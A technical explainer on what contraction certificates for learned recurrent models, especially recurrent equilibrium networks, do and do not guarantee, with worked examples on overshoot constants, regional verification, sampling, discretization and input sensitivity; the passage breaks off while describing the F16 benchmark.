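# What a contraction guarantee on a learned recurrent model does and does not certify

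## Recurrent models and the definition of contraction

A recurrent model is a mathematical model that keeps an internal state and updates it at each step from the old state and a new input. Engineers fit such models to recorded data to predict how a physical system will respond, estimate quantities that no sensor measures, or control a machine. A recurrent model is contracting if any two runs of it under the same inputs approach each other at least exponentially fast, however far apart they start. Ordinary training does not guarantee contraction, but some architectures are contracting for every setting of their weights. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) introduced one of these, the recurrent equilibrium network (REN), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* and described its built-in guarantees as relevant to safety-critical systems. How much trust the guarantees warrant depends on what the definition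 of contraction covers.

### What a recurrent model is, and what training sets

In symbols, a recurrent model is a pair of equations:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)),  y(t) = g(x(t), u(t)).

Here u(t) is the input at step t, y(t) is the output, and x(t) is the state, a list of n numbers that the model carries from one step to the next. In a model of a heated room, the input might be the heater's setting and the output the predicted air temperature. The state would have to hold whatever else matters for the next prediction, such as how warm the walls are, although the numbers in a learned state rarely have so clear a meaning. Given an initial state and a sequence of inputs, the model passes through a sequence of states called a trajectory. Nothing in f is random, so the initial state and the inputs determine the whole trajectory.

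The designer chooses the general form of f and g, and training adjusts their parameters to make some measure of error small. In a REN, the parameters are a matrix of weights and a vector of biases. The activation function, a simple nonlinear curve that the network applies to each of its internal signals, stays fixed during training. A common measure of error is the simulation error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the recorded outputs and the outputs the model produces when it runs on its own with the recorded inputs.

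Revay and colleagues allow the initial state to be either given with the data or estimated in training. When the model is in use, the initial state is often unknown. Someone who starts the room model on a winter afternoon can read the thermometer but has to guess the temperature of the walls. A model whose predictions depended on that guess forever would be of little use, and contraction is a way of ruling this out.

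### The inequality

Revay and colleagues call a model contracting if, for any two initial states a and b and any input sequence that drives both trajectories, the states satisfy

|x_a(t) − x_b(t)| ≤ K α^t |a − b|

at every step t, for some K > 0 and some α that is at least 0 and below 1. The bars stand for ordinary (Euclidean) distance. In words: the distance between the two trajectories at time t is at most K α^t times the distance between their starting points.

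The phrase "any two initial states" makes this a global property. The two states need not be close together or resemble anything in the training data. The input sequence is also arbitrary, but both trajectories must receive the same one; differing inputs require a separate calculation. In *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021), Manchester, Revay and Wang explain that the inequality has to hold for arbitrary inputs because the purpose of a model is to compute responses to inputs it was not trained on. A guarantee restricted to the training inputs would not cover those responses.

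The order of the quantifiers also matters. As Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016) write it out in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, the same pair of constants must work for all pairs of starting points and all starting times. If each pair of starting points could have its own K, every pair of trajectories would still converge eventually, but no single number would limit how far apart they might drift first, so an engineer could not compute a bound in advance.

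The number α is the contraction rate. The bound is multiplied by α at each step, so a smaller α means faster contraction. With α = 0.5 the bound halves at every step, while with α = 0.99 it takes 69 steps to halve. If α = 0, the model's state after one step does not depend on where it started. In continuous time, "contraction rate" often refers instead to the number c in e^(−ct), and a larger c means faster contraction.

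K is the overshoot constant, the factor by which the distance may grow before it shrinks. At t = 0 the inequality becomes |a − b| ≤ K |a − b|, so K must be at least 1, as Tran and colleagues require. The distance can exceed its starting value only if K is greater than 1.

Even in a model with a two-number state, the gap between two trajectories can grow before it shrinks to zero. Manchester and colleagues use, for another purpose, the matrix A with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0). Let the model be x(t+1) = A x(t) + u(t), and start two trajectories that differ by (0, 1). Their difference becomes (2, 0), then (1, 0), then (0.5, 0), so the distance between them runs 1, 2, 1, 0.5. From the second step on, the distance halves every time, so α = 0.5 is the right long-run rate, but the smallest K that works for every pair of starting states at that rate is about 4.12. A slower rate allows a smaller K.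 With α = 0.9, K = 2.3 is enough for the same model.

So the word "contracting" alone gives little quantitative information. A model with α = 0.99 and K = 10 satisfies the definition, but its bound exceeds the initial gap between the two trajectories for the first 229 steps.

### Where the idea comes from

Control engineers usually credit contraction analysis to Lohmiller and Slotine's *On Contraction Analysis for Non-linear Systems* (1998). The analyst linearizes the model along every trajectory and shows that each infinitesimal displacement shrinks, under some measure of length that may vary across the state space. Trajectories a finite distance apart must then converge too. According to Tran and colleagues, fluid mechanics and differential geometry inspired the approach.

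In their tutorial *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, Bullo, Coogan and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to Banach's work on fixed points and list Demidovich and Krasovskii among those who brought such ideas to dynamical systems. Incremental stability, a related notion that developed separately, also requires any two trajectories to converge, but not necessarily exponentially.

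Tran and colleagues proved that the infinitesimal condition and the inequality above are equivalent for discrete-time models with smooth f, provided the measure of length stays between fixed limits. Without those limits, a gap that doubles at every step could appear to halve because the unit of length quadruples at every step. Revay and colleagues use the inequality itself as their definition, which is convenient for neural networks because some common activation functions have a kink and so are not smooth. To ensure that a network satisfies the inequality, a designer imposes matrix conditions on its weights.

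### A model small enough to check by hand

Consider a model whose state is a single number h:

h(t+1) = 0.5 tanh(h(t)) + u(t).

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1. The factor 0.5 stands for a learned weight. In *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026), Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues study networks in which the next state is a weight matrix times the activation function applied to the old state, plus a weighted input. The model here is such a network with one unit.

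This model is contracting with α = 0.5 and K = 1. If two states a and b receive the same input, the input cancels when we subtract the next states, leaving 0.5 (tanh a − tanh b). The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so this difference is at most half the size of a − b. The same argument applies at every later step, so after t steps the gap is at most 0.5^t times its initial size. Gokhale and colleagues give the general test, which is that a discrete-time model is contracting if one step always multiplies the distance between two states by at most some fixed number below 1.

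Now hold the input at u = 1 and start one trajectory at 0 and another at −1.

| Step | Start at 0 | Start at −1 | Gap | Bound (0.5^t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.619 | 0.381 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.381 | 1.275 | 0.106 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.441 | 1.428 | 0.013 | 0.125 |

Both trajectories approach 1.448, the value that the update leaves unchanged when u = 1. The gap closes much faster than the bound requires because the bound is based on the steepest part of the curve, and both trajectories soon leave that part. Near 1.448, one step shrinks a small gap to about a tenth of its size. The constant α is a worst case over all states, so gaps may shrink much faster on the trajectories a model follows in practice.

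### Two trajectories, and no destination

The table shows that the model settles at 1.448, but contraction is a different property from the stability of an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a state that the model stays in once it is there, for a given constant input. As Zamani and Tabuada (2010) explain in *Backstepping design for incremental stability*, the stability of an equilibrium compares trajectories with that one state, while incremental stability, the family to which contraction belongs, compares arbitrary trajectories with each other.

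For linear models the distinction makes no difference. The gap between two trajectories of a linear model obeys the same equation as the state does when the input is zero, so if the state decays to zero, the gap does too. The distinction can matter for nonlinear models. With a weight of 2 instead of 0.5 and zero input, the example model becomes h(t+1) = 2 tanh(h(t)). It has stable equilibria at 1.915 and −1.915, and each attracts every trajectory that starts on its own side of zero. Trajectories that start at 0.1 and −0.1 therefore end up 3.83 apart, so the model is not contracting even though both equilibria are stable.

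Larger networks can even be chaotic, with nearby trajectories rapidly separating, which contraction rules out. Manchester and colleagues point out that chaos can occur in a standard recurrent network with sigmoid activations (S-shaped curves like tanh), even though all its states stay within fixed limits.

Gokhale and colleagues note that if a model has a one-step factor below 1 and its update rule does not change over time, as when the input is constant, then it has exactly one equilibrium and every trajectory converges to it exponentially fast. The equilibrium's location depends on the weights and the input, and it cannot be inferred from the constants K and α. The tanh model settles at 1.448 when u = 1, at 0 when u = 0 and at −1.448 when u = −1, with α = 0.5 in all three cases.

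When the input varies, there may be no resting point. If u alternates between 1 and −1, every trajectory of the tanh model ends up alternating between about 0.698 and −0.698. If u(t) = t, every trajectory grows without limit, but the gap between any two of them still at least halves at each step. Tran and colleagues distinguish contraction from "convergent dynamics", an older notion that requires one bounded trajectory to which all the others converge, and show more generally that a contracting system need not have such a trajectory.

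Contraction is easy to confuse with forward invariance. A set of states is forward-invariant if no trajectory that is inside it ever leaves. Tran and colleagues need this property because they allow a system to be contracting on only part of the state space, and the inequality would stop applying if a trajectory left that part. The REN definition covers the whole state space, which is trivially forward-invariant because no trajectory can leave it.

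### What a user would want to know

The inequality involves two trajectories of one model under the same input sequence. It does not include forbidden states, measurements of the real system, or the model's purpose, all of which matter to someone deciding whether to rely on the model. Suppose that the heated room is now a laboratory cold store and that a contracting recurrent model sets the cooling. Is the model robust, so that a wrong guess about the initial state or a slightly faulty thermometer changes its behaviour only slightly? Does it respect constraints, such as a maximum temperature for the store? Is it accurate, in that the store does what the model predicts? Does it pursue the intended goal of preserving the samples, or something that merely looked similar during training?

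## How a learned model is given the guarantee

The questions a contraction guarantee can help answer depend on what goes into its proof. In a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), the formula that generates the weights ensures contraction, so the guarantee holds before training starts. Designers cannot use that formula for a machine whose equations they did not choose, such as an aircraft under a learned controller. For such systems, some researchers train a metric alongside the controller and verify an inequality over a region of states. Others only penalize violations of the inequality at sampled states, which takes less computation but proves much less.

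### The equations of a REN

Revay and colleagues build a REN from a linear part and a layer of activation functions, connected in a loop. At each step,

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B₁ w(t) + B₂ u(t) + b_x

v(t) = C₁ x(t) + D₁₁ w(t) + D₁₂ u(t) + b_v

w(t) = σ(v(t))

y(t) = C₂ x(t) + D₂₁ w(t) + D₂₂ u(t) + b_y

Here v contains the inputs to the activation functions and w contains their outputs. The function σ acts on each entry of v separately. The capital letters are weight matrices and the b's are biases.

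Since v depends on w and w depends on v, a program running a general REN has to solve an equation for w at every step. The solution is the "equilibrium" in the name. If D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, as it does for an ordinary deep network, each activation depends only on earlier ones, and the program can compute them in order without solving an equation.

The contraction proof uses only one property of σ, that its slope between any two points lies between 0 and 1. Tanh satisfies this, and so does the ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged.

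### Why the gap shrinks

Take two trajectories under the same input and write Δ for the difference between them. When we subtract one set of equations from the other, the input terms and the biases cancel:

Δx(t+1) = A Δx(t) + B₁ Δw(t),  Δv(t) = C₁ Δx(t) + D₁₁ Δw(t).

The proof measures the difference Δx between the two states by V = ΔxᵀPΔx. The matrix P, called the metric, is positive definite, so V is positive unless the states coincide. If P is the identity matrix, V is the square of the ordinary distance. Other choices of P can weight some directions more heavily than others.

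Revay and colleagues prove that a REN is contracting if there are a metric P and a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries for which the matrix

[ P, −C₁ᵀΛ ; −ΛC₁, 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ ] − [A B₁]ᵀ P [A B₁]

is positive definite (the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks). Multiplying this matrix on both sides by the differences Δx and Δw turns the condition into

V(t+1) < V(t) − 2 ΔwᵀΛ(Δv − Δw)

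whenever the two states differ. The slope restriction takes care of the last term. Because the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, each entry of Δw lies between zero and the matching entry of Δv, so the product Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) is never negative. The entries of Λ weight these products, and the weighted sum is not negative either. Hence V(t+1) < V(t).

A quantity that falls at every step can still level off above zero, so the proof needs a fixed rate. The matrix is positive definite, so its smallest eigenvalue μ is positive, and V falls by at least μ|Δx|² per step. This drop is at least (μ/λ_max)V, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of P. So V(t+1) ≤ β V(t), with β = 1 − μ/λ_max, which is below 1.

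Together, P and Λ are a certificate. Anyone who has them and the weights can check the inequality without repeating the training.

### From V to the constants K and α

The definition of contraction is about ordinary distance, and converting V into distance produces the overshoot constant. V is never less than λ_min|Δx|² and never more than λ_max|Δx|², where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of P. Using one bound at time t and the other at time 0 gives

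|Δx(t)| ≤ √(λ_max/λ_min) · (√β)^t · |Δx(0)|.

K is the square root of the condition number of P (the ratio of P's largest eigenvalue to its smallest), and α is the square root of β.

The square root on β is easy to miss because Revay and colleagues use the letter α for the rate of V in their proof. If V shrinks by a factor of 0.81 per step, the proven factor for distance is 0.9. After ten steps, 35% of the initial gap remains, but a reader who mistook 0.81 for the distance factor would expect 12%. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (Shakib, 2025) avoids the ambiguity by writing the square of the rate into the inequality, so the number a designer specifies bounds the distance rate directly.

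For example, the two-number model whose gap first doubled has a provable distance rate of 0.9 in the metric given by the diagonal matrix P with entries 1 and 7.2.

| Step | Difference | Distance | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 7.2 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

V falls at every step even while the distance doubles, because this P gives the second coordinate 7.2 times the weight of the first. K is the square root of P's condition number, √7.2, or about 2.7. A K of 2.3 is enough for this model at the same rate, so a K computed from P can overstate the possible overshoot.

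### Weights that satisfy the inequality automatically

The inequality contains products of unknowns, such as ΛC₁ and AᵀPA, which make it awkward to enforce while training changes the weights. Revay and colleagues remove the products by a change of variables. They introduce an invertible matrix E and a positive-definite matrix R, and they work with F = EA, G = EB₁, J = ΛC₁ and L = ΛD₁₁ in place of the original weights. It is then enough that the matrix H with these three rows of blocks is positive definite:

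( E + Eᵀ − R,  −Jᵀ,  Fᵀ )

( −J,  2Λ − L − Lᵀ,  Gᵀ )

( F,  G,  R )

The metric is P = EᵀR⁻¹E. Every block of H is now a simple sum of unknowns, so a program can choose H first and then compute the weights from it.

The program sets H = XᵀX + εI, where X is any square real matrix and ε is a small positive constant. This makes H positive definite, because zᵀHz = |Xz|² + ε|z|² is positive for every nonzero z. The program then takes F, G and R from the bottom row of H and J from the middle row. If D₁₁ has entries only below its diagonal, the middle block gives both Λ (half the block's diagonal) and L (the block's entries below the diagonal, with the sign reversed). The top-left block gives E, up to an antisymmetric part that training can set freely. Multiplying by the inverses of E and Λ recovers A, B₁, C₁ and D₁₁.

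With a single state and no activation functions, the whole construction fits on one line. If p and q are the two columns of X, the update is x(t+1) = a x(t) plus input terms, with

a = 2 p·q / (|p|² + |q|² + 2ε).

2|p·q| never exceeds |p|² + |q|², so a lies strictly between −1 and 1, whatever numbers X contains. With p = (3, 1), q = (2, 5) and a tiny ε, a is about 0.56.

Revay and colleagues call this a direct parameterization because every vector of real numbers corresponds to a contracting model. Standard training methods can then adjust the parameters without constraints. In one of their models, with 75 states and 150 activation functions, X is a 300-by-300 matrix that holds about three quarters of the parameters.

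Every parameter vector gives some K and some α below 1, but no single K or α works for all of them. In the one-state example, p = q = (10, 0) and ε = 0.001 give a = 0.99999, so a gap takes about 69,000 steps to halve. A designer who needs faster contraction can build a rate into H that every model then meets. This does not limit K, which still depends on the P that training reaches.

### The guarantee before training and after bad training

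The guarantee does not depend on the training data. The data affect only which vector of real parameters training reaches, and every such vector gives a contracting REN. The model is therefore contracting when its parameters are random and at every step of training. If someone trains the cold-store model on records with the temperatures in the wrong order, or on records from a different building, it has the same kind of certificate as a model trained on good data.

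Revay and colleagues used the first of these facts in a control experiment, drawing the entries of X at random to obtain a contracting model with 50 states and 500 activation functions. This approach is appealing because the random dynamics stay fixed and only the output map has to be fitted, which can be an ordinary least-squares problem. It requires the dynamics to be stable without any training.

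Some parameters could take any values at all without affecting contraction:

| Parameters | Role | In the contraction inequality? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B₁ | produce the next state from the old state and the activations | yes |
| C₁, D₁₁ | feed the state and the activations into the activation functions | yes |
| B₂, D₁₂ | feed the input into the state and the activation functions | no |
| C₂, D₂₁, D₂₂ | produce the output | no |
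| b_x, b_v, b_y | biases | no |

The input matrices and the biases drop out when we subtract two trajectories under the same input. The output matrices drop out because the output does not feed back into the state. Someone could reverse the sign of every output of the cold-store controller, so that it calls for heat when it should cool, and the certificate would still be valid, with the same K and α. Changing the biases can move the state at which the model settles under a constant input, again with the same K and α. (The gain bounds that Revay and colleagues also offer do involve the input and output matrices, though still not the biases.)

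Shakib's method for shrinking a trained REN also separates contraction from fit. It replaces the state of n numbers with a shorter one, using a matrix whose columns are the directions of the old state to keep. The old metric P then determines how to project the dynamics onto those directions. The projection never increases distances measured with P, so the small model satisfies the contraction inequality at the same rate. This holds for any number of independent directions, even one. How well the small model predicts depends on which directions the designer keeps, and Shakib uses a separate algorithm to choose them.

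### Which weights the condition excludes

A model can fail the matrix inequality and still be contracting, so a conservative inequality may exclude useful weights. In *Contracting Neural Networks*, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) derive sharper conditions for recurrent networks simpler than RENs, including the continuous-time network dx/dt = −x + σ(Wx + Bu), where W is the weight matrix.

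The weights that a contraction condition allows depend on the slopes it assumes the activation can have. For a single unit, if the slope can be anywhere between −1 and 1, W must also lie between −1 and 1. If the slope is always between 0 and 1, as it is for tanh and the ReLU, any W below 1 satisfies the condition, however negative. The REN inequality uses this narrower range. For their continuous-time network, Gokhale and colleagues add a formula that produces all the weight matrices that satisfy the condition for this range, and no others, so training can search the whole set without constraints.

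They tried the formula in an image classifier. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the classifier reached 78.3% accuracy with 134,000 parameters, compared with 74.0% for an earlier contraction-based design with 172,000. Their classifier also let the weights vary with the image, so the sharper condition may not account for all of the gain. The sharper condition allows a wider choice of contracting models, but it doesn't strengthen what contraction implies about each of them.

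### Learning a metric and verifying it over a region

The REN formula works because the designer writes all of the model's equations. But a quadrotor's equations of motion come from physics, and a controller supplies only the commands. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, 2026) therefore train two networks together. One computes the commands from the state, and the other computes a metric M(x) that can vary with the state. The controlled system is contracting at rate c, in the continuous-time sense, if a matrix built from M and the equations of motion has no positive eigenvalue at any state in a chosen region.

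A region contains infinitely many states, so the verifier works with boxes of states. For each box, it computes lower and upper limits that hold throughout the box for every entry of the matrix. With ten state variables, the matrix has 100 entries, so there are more than 10³⁰ combinations of limits to test. Harapanahalli and colleagues use a theorem that reduces the number to 1,024.

They also rearrange the inequality, because this kind of calculation treats repeated appearances of a variable as independent. In a one-dimensional example, two algebraically equal forms of the condition give the ranges −5.75 to 1.5 and −5 to 0, and only the second proves that the quantity is never positive.

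The training loss is computed from these limits, so a loss of zero is a proof for the whole region. On a quadrotor model with ten states, training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The region allowed positions within 10 units of the origin in each direction, velocities within 5, and roll and pitch angles within π/8, about 22 degrees. The verified rate was 0.1, with M between 1 and 50 times the identity. By the same reasoning as for P, this allows an overshoot constant of √50, or about 7.1. The resulting bound on ordinary distance stays above the initial gap for the first 19.6 units of time.

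### Why trajectories must stay in the region

A regional certificate, unlike a REN's, applies only while trajectories stay in the region, and verifying the inequality does not prove that they stay there. Harapanahalli and colleagues report that some simulated trajectories left the verified region. The controller brought them back, but the certificate did not cover the time they spent outside. The researchers list a proof that trajectories stay inside as future work.

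Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, gives an example that can be checked by hand. The system is dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁², on the square where both coordinates lie between −2 and 2. A constant metric proves contraction at every point of the square. But at the corner (2, 2), x₂ increases at a rate of 2, so a trajectory starting there immediately leaves the square.

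The proof can fail even when both trajectories stay inside the region. The inequality shows that tiny displacements shrink, and the proof extends this to a finite gap by joining the two states with a curve and adding up its pieces. As the curve moves with the system, its middle may leave the region while its ends stay inside, and the inequality does not cover the pieces outside. Preciado notes that a convex region that no trajectory leaves is sufficient, because the straight line between any two of its states starts inside the region and stays there as the system moves it.

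Harapanahalli and colleagues offer a different condition for following a planned flight path. If a tube around the path, measured in the learned metric, fits inside the verified region, then every trajectory that starts in the tube stays there and converges to the path. Finding the largest such tube is hard, so they also give a simpler version that uses ordinary distance. For hovering at the centre of the quadrotor's region, the nearest boundary is the angle limit, 0.39 away. Dividing this distance by √50 gives the radius of the ball in which the simpler version guarantees convergence, about 0.056, although the region extends 10 units in each position coordinate. The largest tube may be much larger than this ball, but the guarantee still doesn't cover every starting state in the verified region.

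For a model of two connected power generators, Preciado uses a separate energy argument to show that some trajectories stay in the region where the metric is certified. The model's energy never increases, so trajectories that start below a certain energy level stay below it. On the smallest square he tested, where the angle and speed deviations are at most 0.25, his method certified a metric in all 20 training runs. The energy argument gives an invariant set inside that square, and the speed deviation in this set never exceeds about 0.155. On the two larger squares, no run succeeded within the main computing budget. He also found a constant 2-by-2 matrix that certifies the smallest square, so the neural network was not needed there.

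Applying a learned model's certificate to the plant it models also requires bounding the model's error. Preciado derives how much model error a metric can tolerate, given bounds on the error and its derivatives throughout the region. He tested this by fitting equations to 12 noiseless trajectories of a known system. The fit matched its derivative targets to about 15 decimal places, but the targets were approximations, and the remaining error used up about 95% of the certificate's margin. He could compute that figure because he knew the true equations. He points out that a finite set of measurements does not supply the required error bounds for an unknown plant.

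### Penalties and sampled checks

A method that takes less computation checks the contraction inequality at sampled states during training and adds a penalty wherever it fails. A penalty of zero means the inequality holds at those samples. Suppose one step of a model halves the distance between nearby trajectories at every sampled state but triples it in a narrow interval between two samples. The penalty is zero, but nearby trajectories move apart as they pass through that interval.

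Turning samples into a proof requires a bound on how fast the tested quantity can change between them. Suppose every state in the region is within a distance τ of some sample, and the quantity changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the quantity is below −Lτ at every sample, it stays below zero throughout the region. Preciado uses this argument with L computed from the equations, since an L estimated from the same samples might not hold between them.

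In his experiments with a grid of 121 by 121 points, 19 of 20 training runs stalled without a certificate because the training margin was smaller than Lτ, the margin the proof required. With 2,001 points per side and a training margin tied to Lτ, 19 of 20 runs produced a certificate. A rejected metric might still have been valid, because the check can fail when the true margin is small.

The number of points required rises steeply with the number of states. Preciado estimates about 250,000 points for two states and 4 × 10¹⁷ for six, extrapolating from his two-state results and assuming that the ratio of margin to L stays the same. This helps explain why training on samples is attractive for larger systems, and why a paper that reports only a low contraction penalty has usually not proved contraction.

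### Time steps and rounding

A computer advances a continuous-time model in discrete steps, and the stepped model may not be contracting even if the original is. Consider dx/dt = −x + tanh(−4x + u), a one-unit example of the network that Gokhale and colleagues study. The gap between any two of its trajectories shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least 1. The simplest numerical method replaces x by x + h(−x + tanh(−4x + u)), where h is the step size. One step multiplies a small gap by a number between 1 − 5h and 1 − h, so the computed model is contracting only for h below 0.4. With h = 1 and u = 0, trajectories that start at 0.1 and −0.1 end up alternating between values near 1 and −1 and stay about 2 apart.

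In the other direction, Gokhale and colleagues prove that weights satisfying their discrete-time condition also satisfy the continuous-time one. A REN in the form above is a discrete-time model, so its proof already covers the steps the program takes.

Rounding can also make a certificate check invalid. Preciado treats the stored weights as exact numbers and rounds every bound in the unfavourable direction, so a positive result remains valid despite the computer's limited precision. The REN proof assumes exact arithmetic and an exact solution for w, which a program can only approximate when the activations depend on one another in a loop. These small errors act as disturbances that differ between the two trajectories, so on a real machine the gap should shrink to roughly the size of the accumulated errors, not necessarily to zero.

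## Bounds on the effect of initial states and input perturbations

A contraction certificate gives a rate α and an overshoot constant K, which can be used to calculate how long an error in the initial state will matter. The effect of a faulty input, such as a reading from a thermometer that runs slightly high, also depends on how strongly the model responds to its inputs, which the contraction inequality does not bound.

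### What convergence rules out

Under a given input sequence, a contracting model cannot settle into two different long-run patterns. Trajectories that did so would stay some minimum distance apart, but the distance between trajectories starting at a and b is at most K α^t |a − b|, which shrinks to zero as t grows.

Physical systems do not always behave this way. Revay and colleagues simulated a type of equation used in models of combustion, in which a local reaction pushes the value at each point towards 0 if it is below one half and towards 1 if it is above. Two simulations with the same boundary values, one starting at 1 everywhere and the other at 0, did not converge to each other. They then trained a contracting REN to estimate the equation's state from the boundary value and one measurement at the centre. Its estimate started at 0 and quickly approached the true state, which had started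 at 1. This is compatible with contraction because the measurement was one of the REN's inputs, and a different outcome would have produced different measurements.

Contraction also rules out chaos, which can occur in physical systems as well as in networks. Manchester and colleagues give the example of a double pendulum with a large initial swing. If an error of one part in a billion doubles at every step, it becomes as large as the state itself in 30 steps. In a contracting model, the same error never exceeds K times its initial size.

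The inequality also bounds the effect of a one-off disturbance. If a disturbance shifts the state by a distance d at step s, the disturbed and undisturbed trajectories receive the same input from then on, so the gap between them at a later step t is at most K α^(t−s) d.

*Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (Zhang, Wang and Manchester, 2025) reports α = 0.9 and K ≈ 3.03 for a model of four carts connected by springs and dampers. With these constants, the bound drops below the size of the original shift after 11 steps and below 1% of it after 55. The data were sampled at 50 Hz, so 55 steps take 1.1 seconds.

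This is a drawback when a model should remember something. Suppose the cold-store controller should keep its compressor off after an electrical fault until someone resets it. If the fault changes the inputs for only one step, the outputs of a contracting REN converge to what they would have been without the fault. A rate close to 1 can make the memory last longer, but not indefinitely.

### When the inputs differ

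A thermometer that always reads a little high disturbs the model at every step. To bound the effect, we need the model's one-step sensitivity to its input, L. From the same state, two inputs u and v lead to next states at most L|u − v| apart.

Now take two trajectories whose inputs never differ by more than δ. At each step, the difference in inputs shifts the state by at most Lδ, and each shift then fades like a one-off disturbance. The most recent shift contributes at most K L δ to the gap, the one before it at most K α L δ, the one before that at most K α² L δ, and so on. The sum 1 + α + α² + … is at most 1/(1 − α), so

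|x_a(t) − x_b(t)| ≤ K α^t |a − b| + K L δ / (1 − α).

To make the argument exact, we can replace one input sequence with the other one step at a time. Each new trajectory differs from the previous one only because of the shift at that step. The definition of contraction bounds the gap between each consecutive pair of trajectories, and the total gap is at most the sum of these gaps. The metric P gives the same result. In the distance that P defines, the gap shrinks by the factor α at every step, and K enters when we convert back to ordinary distance.

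The first term of the bound decays to zero, but the second remains because the disturbance never stops. The model h(t+1) = 0.5 tanh(h(t)) + u(t) has α = 0.5, K = 1 and L = 1, so if two input sequences stay within 0.1 of each other, the states are eventually within 0.2 of each other. This bound is nearly tight around zero, where constant inputs of 0.05 and −0.05 make the model settle at about 0.0997 and −0.0997. Farther from zero, tanh is flatter, and constant inputs of 1 and 1.1 lead to states only 0.11 apart.

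With α = 0.99 and K and L still equal to 1, the same calculation gives 10. If the state normally lies between −1 and 1, that bound is true but useless. It isn't necessarily loose, though. In the linear model x(t+1) = 0.99 x(t) + u(t), a constant input difference of 0.1 pushes the states almost 10 apart, because earlier differences decay slowly and accumulate.

The bound also depends on which constants the proof provides. Several pairs of constants are valid for the two-number model whose gap first doubled. When the inputs differ by at most 0.1, the worst eventual gap is about 0.51, but the bounds are higher:

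| Constants | Bound on the eventual gap |
|---|---|
| α = 0.5, K = 4.12 | 0.82 |
| α = 0.9, K = 2.3 | 2.3 |
| α = 0.9, K = 2.7 (computed from P) | 2.7 |

The pair with the largest overshoot constant gives the best bound here, because its faster rate more than compensates.

L does not appear in the contraction certificate. In a REN, L depends partly on the input matrices B₂ and D₁₂, which the contraction condition does not constrain. Multiplying both matrices by 1,000 has the same effect as multiplying every input by 1,000. K and α stay the same, but L and the effect of a faulty sensor become 1,000 times larger.

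### Incremental gain

The usual way to limit sensitivity is to bound the incremental gain, which compares whole sequences of inputs and outputs. A model has incremental gain at most γ if, for any two input sequences from the same initial state and any number of steps,

√(Σ|y_a(t) − y_b(t)|²) ≤ γ √(Σ|u_a(t) − u_b(t)|²).

Each square root measures the total size of a change over all the steps so far. γ is also called a Lipschitz bound. If the initial states differ, the inequality has an extra term that depends on them.

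An ordinary gain bound is weaker than an incremental one. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) uses the ordinary version, in which γ limits the size of the output relative to the size of the input, apart from a term for the initial state. For example, a model that outputs 0 for any input below 1 and otherwise repeats the input has an ordinary gain of 1. But inputs of 0.999 and 1 produce outputs of 0 and 1, so the output changes by 1,000 times as much as the input, and the ratio grows as the lower input approaches 1. Readers have to check which definition applies to a prescribed "L2-bound", such as the one in *L2RU* (2025), a paper on state-space models.

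Revay and colleagues prove that every contracting REN in their parameterization has an incremental gain bounded by some finite γ. They start with the matrix in the contraction condition, which is positive definite with some margin, and subtract a matrix built from the input and output weights. The subtracted matrix shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/γ, so for large enough γ the difference is still positive definite, which proves the bound. The required γ depends on weights that contraction doesn't restrict.

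The model x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t) with output y(t) = c x(t) has contraction constants α = 0.5 and K = 1 for any c. Its gain is 2|c|, which is 2 when c = 1 and 2,000 when c = 1,000.

To guarantee a small gain, a designer has to choose γ and build it into the formula for the weights. The proof then uses a stronger condition on the quantity V that measures the gap between two states:

V(t+1) ≤ V(t) + γ|Δu(t)|² − (1/γ)|Δy(t)|².

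Differences in the input can increase V by only a limited amount, which differences in the output reduce. If both trajectories start from the same state, V starts at zero, and because V is never negative, summing the inequality over time gives the gain bound. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025), which uses RENs, describes such bounds as essential for stability when the model is not exact.

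Zhang and colleagues show how quickly the constants in a guarantee can multiply. In their model, the total change in the output is between 0.1 and 5 times the total change in the input, so running the model backwards can reconstruct the inputs. An input perturbation can grow by a factor of 5 on the way to the output and by a factor of 10 on the way back, so the reconstruction error can be 50 times the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues searched for the worst case with a perturbation of total size at most 1 and an initial-state error of at most 0.1. For these limits, their constants give a total error bound of about 95, of which about 45 comes from the initial state. The errors they found stayed below the theoretical bound.

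A bound on total squared change gives only a loose bound on the change at each instant. Suppose γ = 10 and a sensor is wrong by 0.01 at every one of 10,000 steps. The total size of the input error (the square root of the summed squares) is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the total size of the output change is at most 10. Spread evenly, this is a change of 0.1 per step, but the gain bound alone does not exclude a single jump of 10. This matters for the cold store, where one warm hour could spoil the samples. The bound with K, L and α does apply at each instant, but it limits the change in the state rather than the output, and its constants may be large.

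### Measured sensitivity on the F16 benchmark

Revay and colleagues used recordings from a ground vibration test of an F16 fighter to test the effect of prescribing γ. A shaker on a wing vibrated the aircraft, and three accelerometers recorded the response. The researchers trained RENs, a standard recurrent network, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent network with gates that control how much of the old state it keeps. Each model had about 118,000 parameters. They used four experiments for training and three others for testing.

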